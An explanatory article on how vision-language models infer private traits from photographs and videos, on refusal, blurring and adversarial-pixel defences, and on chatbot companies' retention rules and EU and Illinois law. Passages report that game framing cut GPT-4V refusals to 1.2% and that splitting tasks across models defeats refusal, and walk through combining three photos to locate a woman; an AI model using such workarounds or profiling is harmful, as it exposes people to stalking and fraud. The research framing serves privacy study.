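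The relevant column depends on the attacker. A stalker interested in one woman can't use "unknown" as an answer, but a fraudster with 100,000 videos can discard the uncertain cases and use the rest.

The volunteers often made systematic errors. They guessed that 16.1% of the video-makers worked in marketing or sales, when the true share was 1.8%, and their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy. The models' average accuracy rose from 12% on the videos that showed people least to 39% on those that showed them most.

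Zhang and colleagues also argue that models have moved from recognising objects to interpreting behaviour over time. The evidence for this is limited, because full videos gave no significant advantage over single frames on average, although a set of sampled frames did 4.9 percentage points better than single frames.

### What three harmless photographs can give away

A woman might post three pictures from one account over a few months. The first shows breakfast on her balcony, with a water tower and a pharmacy across the street. The second shows her new fridge, which has a swimming timetable on the door with the Tuesday and Thursday evening sessions circled. In the third, colleagues cut a cake in a staff kitchen, and one of them wears a lanyard in the local hospital's colours.

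A model could use the first picture to narrow her home down to a few streets. It could infer her routine from the timetable and her employer from the lanyard. Together, these details also suggest when her flat is empty, which no single picture shows.

Each step could be wrong. The balcony may be a friend's, the circled sessions may be her daughter's, and the cake may have been for a visiting contractor.

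If all three inferences are right, they narrow the field very quickly. Suppose the city has a million inhabitants, of whom 1 in 200 live in those streets, 1 in 100 work at the hospital and 1 in 500 swim at those sessions. The expected number of people who fit all three is

1,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/100 × 1/500 = 0.1

The first fact leaves 5,000 people, the second 50, and the third an expected 0.1. The woman is one match, and the chance that nobody else in the city fits all three facts is about 90% (e^−0.1).

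This multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that people in those streets are no more likely than anyone else to work at the hospital or swim on Tuesdays. If the hospital is nearby, 1 in 10 of the residents might work there. The expected number of other matches is then 1, and the chance that she is the only match falls to 37%. A wrong fact is worse than a dependent one, because it removes the right woman from the list and may leave a stranger on it.

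Real data shows the same effect. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States. Their own framework tries to score how much a single picture gives away. It sorts attributes into four levels:

- Level 1 attributes identify someone alone, such as a recognisable face or a passport number.
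- Level 2 covers names and sensitive facts such as a medical condition.
- Level 3 attributes, such as age, occupation and clues to location, become risky in combination.
- Level 4 contains mostly harmless context, such as belongings and home interiors.

The levels carry weights of 330, 30, 5 and 1, chosen so that one attribute from a higher level outweighs all lower-level attributes combined. A picture with only level 3 and 4 attributes scores at most 0.514 out of 1, however many it contains, while one showing a single face scores at least 0.711. This weighting fits badly with the framework's purpose, because it ranks a picture that reveals a postcode, a birth date and a gender below one that shows a common name.

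Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked eight models to rate 6,736 pictures. Without guidance, GPT-5.2's ratings were on average 0.197 below the formula's score, and Gemini 3 Flash's were 0.166 below. With the four levels explained in the prompt, the differences shrank to −0.046 and +0.009. The formula's score depends on labels that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash supplied, and people checked only 65 of the pictures. On level 3 attributes, where combinations matter most, people agreed with each other 80% of the time, but with the models only 57% to 59% of the time.

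### Profiles from ten photographs

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much additional photographs help in inferring private traits. Its 251 volunteers each supplied ten photographs and reported their own age, income, health, personality type and eight other traits. These labels are better than an annotator's guesses, but the photographs are less natural because the volunteers had to choose pictures that hinted at their traits, and some substituted similar pictures from public sources.

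Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.2% with five photographs per person and 79.7% with ten. An eleventh photograph added only 0.4 percentage points. The score with five was low largely because those photographs gave no clue to some of the traits.

The team then built HolmesEye, a system in which a vision-language model describes each photograph and compares the photographs in groups of three. A language model uses this output to draft a profile, queries the first model about missing details, and produces the final answers. This raised the score to 90.5%. Fifty people who studied the same kind of albums scored 75.5% and took eleven and a half minutes per profile, compared with under three and a half for HolmesEye.

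These scores include partial credit for near misses, so they are not shares of correct guesses. For a trait on a scale, such as income, a guess of 3 when the true level is 4 has a relative error of a quarter and could score 75%. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how close each answer was, including its own. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed too many people in higher social classes, so the errors were not random.

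### Does reasoning drive the risk more than perception?

Sun and colleagues claim that it does, based on MultiPriv, their benchmark with invented people, which covers 36 kinds of private attribute and nine tasks. Four tasks test perception, such as spotting a name, copying an account number or drawing a box around a face. The other five test reasoning, such as working out whether two pictures show the same person or which medical record belongs to whom.

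| Model | Perception score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.358 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.466 | 0.825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.401 | 0.807 |
| GPT-4o | 0.342 | 0.555 |
| GPT-5 | 0.505 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.579 | 0.456 |

Most models in the benchmark score far higher on reasoning than on perception, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The perception score depends on exact copying and accurate boxes, while much of the reasoning score is plain accuracy on questions about other pictures. A model that draws boxes badly loses perception points even if it can read a medical record as well as a model that draws them accurately.

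A better test is to vary how much a model reasons while keeping the questions the same. The "thinking" versions of three Qwen3-VL models scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the ordinary versions. Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning raised scores by up to 0.07. GPT-5's score instead fell from 0.499 with little reasoning to 0.103 with a lot, while its refusal rate rose from 30% to 68%. Refusals can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5 also gave wrong answers to most of the questions it didn't refuse.

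Results from other studies are also mixed. In the video study, asking for step-by-step analysis raised accuracy on occupation from 32.5% to 42.9% but lowered it on income from 16.5% to 9.5%. Tömekçe and colleagues found that adding reasoning instructions to their prompt raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. When they let GPT-4V zoom in, which helps perception, the share of precise answers about residence rose by 6.5 percentage points.

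MultiPriv shows that models can connect scattered facts about one person, and that small models do it well. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.871, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 0.874. The paper doesn't establish that reasoning matters more than perception. Researchers could test this by giving the models accurate written descriptions of the same pictures. If the scores rose sharply, perception would have been the main limit.

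### Refusal and blurring

Models can refuse to make these inferences. In the 2024 study by Tömekçe and colleagues, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the plainly worded questions, but presenting the task as a game cut refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy from 20.6% to 76.0%. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, refused about half of MultiPriv's reasoning questions and answered 91% of the rest correctly. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, refused about 1% of the same questions.

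Refusal also works poorly when an attacker divides the task, as with the smart-glasses system I-XRAY. In HolmesEye, the first requests are mostly for descriptions of photographs, and the language model that draws the conclusions doesn't need the photographs as input.

Blurring a face makes it harder to link pictures of the same person, but it leaves objects such as an insulin pen or a timetable in view. Choosing what else to hide is difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that models' explanations of which objects gave a person away were often unreliable. Models named common objects such as mobile phones as important clues when those objects made their guesses worse, so a person relying on these explanations could blur the phone and leave the revealing objects visible.

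### Adversarial changes to one's own photographs

The technique that attackers use to steer a chatbot can also serve the owner of a picture. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, adjust a photograph's pixels so that a model declines private questions but still answers ordinary ones, which social media sites may rely on for tagging. They minimise

0.6 · L_private + 0.4 · L_ordinary, with no pixel value changing by more than 6/255

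L_private is low when the model is likely to reply "unknown" to questions about traits such as income or health. L_ordinary is low when it is unlikely to give that reply to questions such as what colour the bus is. The table shows how often three open models answered the private questions:

| Model | Original photograph | Sensitive regions masked | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5% | 60.7% | 23.6% |
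| InstructBLIP | 93.6% | 67.9% | 13.6% |
| Otter | 93.1% | 69.7% | 24.8% |

With the pixel changes, the models still answered 89% to 95% of the ordinary questions. However, the test measured only whether a model answered. It couldn't check whether the answers were right, because the 522 pictures came from a public collection with no information about their owners, and GPT-4o had decided which traits each one might reveal. Some of the answers the method prevented may have been wrong guesses.

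The protection was weaker on private questions that Fan and colleagues had not used in the optimisation, of which InstructBLIP answered 31.6% and Otter 36.0%. It mostly disappeared on other models. When pictures were protected against one of the three models, the other two still answered between about 66% and 93% of such questions. Optimised jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models, but here the poor transfer harms the person who needs protection. All three models are old, and the paper gives no results for current commercial ones.

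The main experiments don't test compression or resizing either. Both can disable adversarial images. Social media sites commonly shrink and recompress uploads, and a snooper could do the same on purpose.

The snooper also benefits from time, because a photograph may stay online for years and its owner can't change the copies that other people have saved. The pixel changes would have to work against every model released in that time, since the snooper needs only one that they don't affect. Taking the timetable off the fridge before photographing it avoids this problem, but the owner has to notice the timetable first.

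## What happens to uploaded photographs, and what the law says

A chatbot can expose someone in a photograph through its answer, for example by naming the street behind her. The upload can also expose her, because it gives the company that runs the chatbot a copy of the picture. The company has that copy even if the model refuses to say who she is or where she lives.

Suppose a woman photographs her father's hospital letter and asks ChatGPT, from her personal account, what the diagnosis means. The letter gives his name, date of birth, illness and doctor's name. Copies of the photograph can remain in several places without her father or his doctor knowing. The answer itself reveals little, because it goes only to her and she has already read the letter.

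### Coordinates in the file

If the woman's phone stored coordinates in the photograph's file, they give the location of her father's kitchen. ChatGPT's model doesn't process them, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* doesn't say whether the company removes them from the stored file. If the company leaves them in, anyone who later obtains the original can read them with ordinary software. She can avoid this by uploading a screenshot of the photograph, which normally has no coordinates.

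The user would still reveal her own approximate location. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, the company estimates a user's general area from her device's IP address and collects her precise location if she chooses to share it.

### Why deleting the chat may not delete the picture

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless the company must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account.

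The picture may also be in the Library, a store of files that users can reuse in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves eligible uploads there automatically. Deleting the chat does not remove this copy, so the woman has to delete it separately. Deleting only the Library copy may leave the letter's content in the chat.

ChatGPT's memory feature can also retain a fact from the letter, such as the father's illness, without keeping the picture. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats and Library files among the sources this feature may draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. ChatGPT may also use remembered details when it writes a web search query, so the illness could in principle appear in a search about something else.

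While a chat remains temporary, ChatGPT doesn't save an uploaded photograph to the Library, create a memory from it or use it for training, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Users have to choose a temporary chat before they upload the photograph.

### Human review and training

OpenAI gives four reasons authorised staff or contractors may look at a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review, which would rule out most medical letters.

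OpenAI may use pictures from personal accounts for training unless the user opts out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks "thumbs down" because ChatGPT misread a dose in a picture, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Anthropic has similar rules for personal accounts. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026, which lets Anthropic train on users' chats unless they opt out. Even if they do, it still trains on chats flagged for safety review and chats they have reported to it. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that users previously had to opt in.

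The training setting also affects how long Anthropic keeps data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally keeps a chat for up to 30 days after the user deletes it, but may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user allows training. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its rules, the company keeps the content for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

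De-identification may do little for the father, because removing the link to his daughter's account doesn't remove his name from a photograph of his letter. Both companies say they reduce or filter personal information before training, but they don't report how well this works on text in images. If his daughter later deletes the chat, Anthropic won't use it in future training, but the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained on it.

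### The companies' terms compared

The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's help pages in autumn 2026, and the Claude entries come from Anthropic's pages in July 2026. The Gemini entries are less certain because they rely on summaries in ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Three-Year Conversation Retention Period* (April 2026).

| Personal accounts | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
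| Training | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Normal storage | Until the user deletes the chat | Until the user deletes the chat | 18 months by default |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Most private ordinary setting | Temporary chat, copy kept up to 30 days | Incognito chat, no training | History off, copy kept 72 hours |

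The three-year rule for Gemini also appears in Google's terms. In March 2025, Google said that it stored reviewed conversations separately from the user's account, so deleting the account's activity did not delete them (Google, 2025). The rules differ between Google's products. According to the *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google doesn't use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that product, and people review answers only after feedback or to deal with abuse or harm.

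Meta told TechCrunch in October 2024 that it might use pictures shared with Meta AI in the United States and Canada to improve the system. That statement is too old to compare with the other companies' current terms.

Business accounts usually offer more protection. If a clinic's receptionist uploaded the father's letter through the clinic's account, OpenAI would not train on it by default. OpenAI's commitments of 8 January 2026 let customers on the Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans control how long it keeps their data, but don't list the cheaper Business plan (OpenAI, 2026). The clinic's administrators may also be able to see what the receptionist uploaded. Proton, a competitor of Google, reports that Google doesn't use files uploaded to its business services to train generative models outside the customer's organisation without permission.

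Many other companies' apps send pictures to OpenAI through its programming interface (API). OpenAI doesn't train on this data by default and normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can arrange for it to keep no content, but OpenAI still scans every uploaded image for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected match for manual review. A reviewer could therefore see an innocent family photograph that was flagged by mistake, even if the customer has arranged zero retention. The app that sent the picture may also keep its own copy, under its own terms.

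### Shared conversations and leaks

The woman might send her brother a link to the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, uploaded images and files can appear in a shared conversation, and anyone with a link from a personal account can open it. The link does not expire. If her brother continues the conversation in his own account, his copy remains after she deletes the link.

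In August 2025, Google briefly indexed public ChatGPT links before OpenAI withdrew the feature that allowed it, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*. Users had to turn on indexing themselves, according to OpenAI help text from April 2025 quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. Neither article reports that pictures appeared in the search results.

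In November 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator, had left nearly two million pictures and videos open to the public, including photographs of women that users had uploaded. A limited web search found no confirmed leak of pictures from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and no regulator's finding about how a chatbot company stored users' pictures.

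### People who never agreed to the upload

Anthropic's terms make the uploader responsible for having the necessary rights and permissions. If the woman used Claude, she would in effect promise that she was allowed to share the letter. Her father has not agreed to those terms, and her promise doesn't remove any legal duties Anthropic has.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy for non-users that it may process their data incidentally. Depending on where they live, non-users may request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion or object to the processing. Anthropic calls these rights limited and may ask for proof of identity. Where European law applies, it aims to answer within a month, with up to two more months for complex requests.

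The father can use these rights only if he knows about the upload and Anthropic can find the letter in somebody else's account. Anthropic could search for his name, but a stranger in a group photograph may have no name attached. Finding her could require a face search through other users' pictures, which would intrude on many more people. Under Article 11 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company need not collect extra information just to identify someone who makes such a request.

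### Photographs under the GDPR

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The letter is clearly personal data because it contains names. A group photograph without names usually is too, since a friend or a face-search engine could identify the people in it. As models get cheaper and better at working out where photographs were taken and linking clues, pictures that once seemed anonymous may also count as personal data.

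Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by specific technical means that allow someone to identify or authenticate a unique person. Storing a group photograph doesn't meet this definition, but turning each face into a vector and matching it against a database does. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

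Article 9 also protects data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership. The father's letter contains health data directly. Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice extend this protection to inferences:

- In 2022, in a case from Lithuania, the court held that publishing a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation indirectly, and that Article 9 therefore applied.
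- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that Article 9 can apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even when it was only probable that the customer would take them.

By this reasoning, a chatbot's guess that a woman has diabetes because of an insulin pen in her kitchen could be health data, even if the pen belongs to her flatmate. Income isn't on Article 9's list, so a guess about her salary gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection. The law is less clear on the kitchen photograph before anyone asks about it. If the possibility of a sensitive inference were enough, Article 9 would cover a huge share of ordinary photographs.

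The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers the daughter's question about her father's letter, but it doesn't cover the receptionist's upload, because she acts for the clinic. It also doesn't cover companies that provide the means for private activities, so OpenAI can have duties over a picture even when the person who uploaded it has none.

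Publishing can end the household exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice denied it to a woman who had put information about her colleagues on a public website. Posting a link to a ChatGPT conversation on a public forum looks similar. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court also denied it to a man whose home security camera filmed the street. His camera recorded continuously, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the exemption covers a passenger who takes one photograph of a stranger on a train.

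### Two bans in the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security-camera footage. The ban targets companies that collect billions of faces for a search engine. A user who uploads a group photograph isn't scraping the web, and a developer that gathers captioned pictures to train a general model isn't obviously building a facial-recognition database, although the trained model may recognise some celebrities.

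The other ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It would clearly cover an app that guessed job applicants' religion from their faces. If the app guessed from a calendar of feast days on the wall, the ban would not apply, because a calendar isn't biometric data, though Article 9 of the GDPR still could. The ban doesn't include inferences about health, age or income.

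A general chatbot is harder to classify because the AI Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose, and developers don't usually offer chatbots for sorting faces. But a recruiter could upload applicants' portraits and ask the chatbot to guess each person's religion. The ban covers use as well as sale, so the recruiter might break it even if the developer didn't. No court appears to have decided such a case.

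### Illinois's biometric privacy act

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects scans of hand or face geometry, among other identifiers, but expressly excludes photographs. Before collecting such a scan, a company must tell the person in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule. People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation for damages, but a company that negligently scanned a million Illinois residents could still owe $1 billion.

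Federal courts have ruled on claims by people whose pictures were uploaded by somebody else. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a judge in Chicago let a man without a Shutterfly account sue over a face scan that the company had allegedly made from a user's photograph. The judge reasoned that the law's exclusion of photographs didn't extend to scans made from them. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), an appeals court in California ruled against a man without a Facebook account whose friends had uploaded pictures of him. The court found that Facebook couldn't identify him from the numbers it had computed from his face.

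A vision-language model also computes numerical vectors from faces. These vectors may fall outside the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act under the reasoning in *Zellmer* if nobody can use them to identify a person. A developer would have a weaker case if its model could match two photographs of the same stranger, as some models do in benchmarks. The GDPR raises a similar question because its definition of biometric data depends partly on whether technical processing allows unique identification. No court appears to have applied either law to the vectors inside a chatbot's model.

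### Who has which duties

A single upload can place different duties on the person who sends it, the business that offers the chatbot and the company that developed the model. The table lists their usual duties, although contracts and the facts of a case can change them.

| Law | Private user | Business using the chatbot | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Usually exempt, unless she publishes the picture or acts for work | Needs a legal basis, must normally inform the people shown, and must have a contract with the developer | Follows the business's instructions for business data; responsible in its own right for personal accounts and training |
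| The two AI Act bans | Exempt for purely private, non-professional use | Must not use a banned system | Must not sell or supply one |
| Illinois act | Covered in principle, but must have obtained a face scan, not just a photograph | Needs notice and a written release before it collects a face scan | The same, if it collects the scan itself |

A chatbot company can't easily tell bystanders that it has their data. Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, but makes an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A clinic can tell its patients that it uses a chatbot for letters, but OpenAI can't realistically contact everyone in the background of its users' holiday photographs and would probably rely on the exception.

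A picture is harder to delete once a developer has trained a model on it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model or obtain it by asking questions. If the father's letter had left a recoverable trace in a model, he might still have a claim against the developer after the file was deleted. A court would then have to decide whether the developer must retrain the model, filter its answers or do nothing more.
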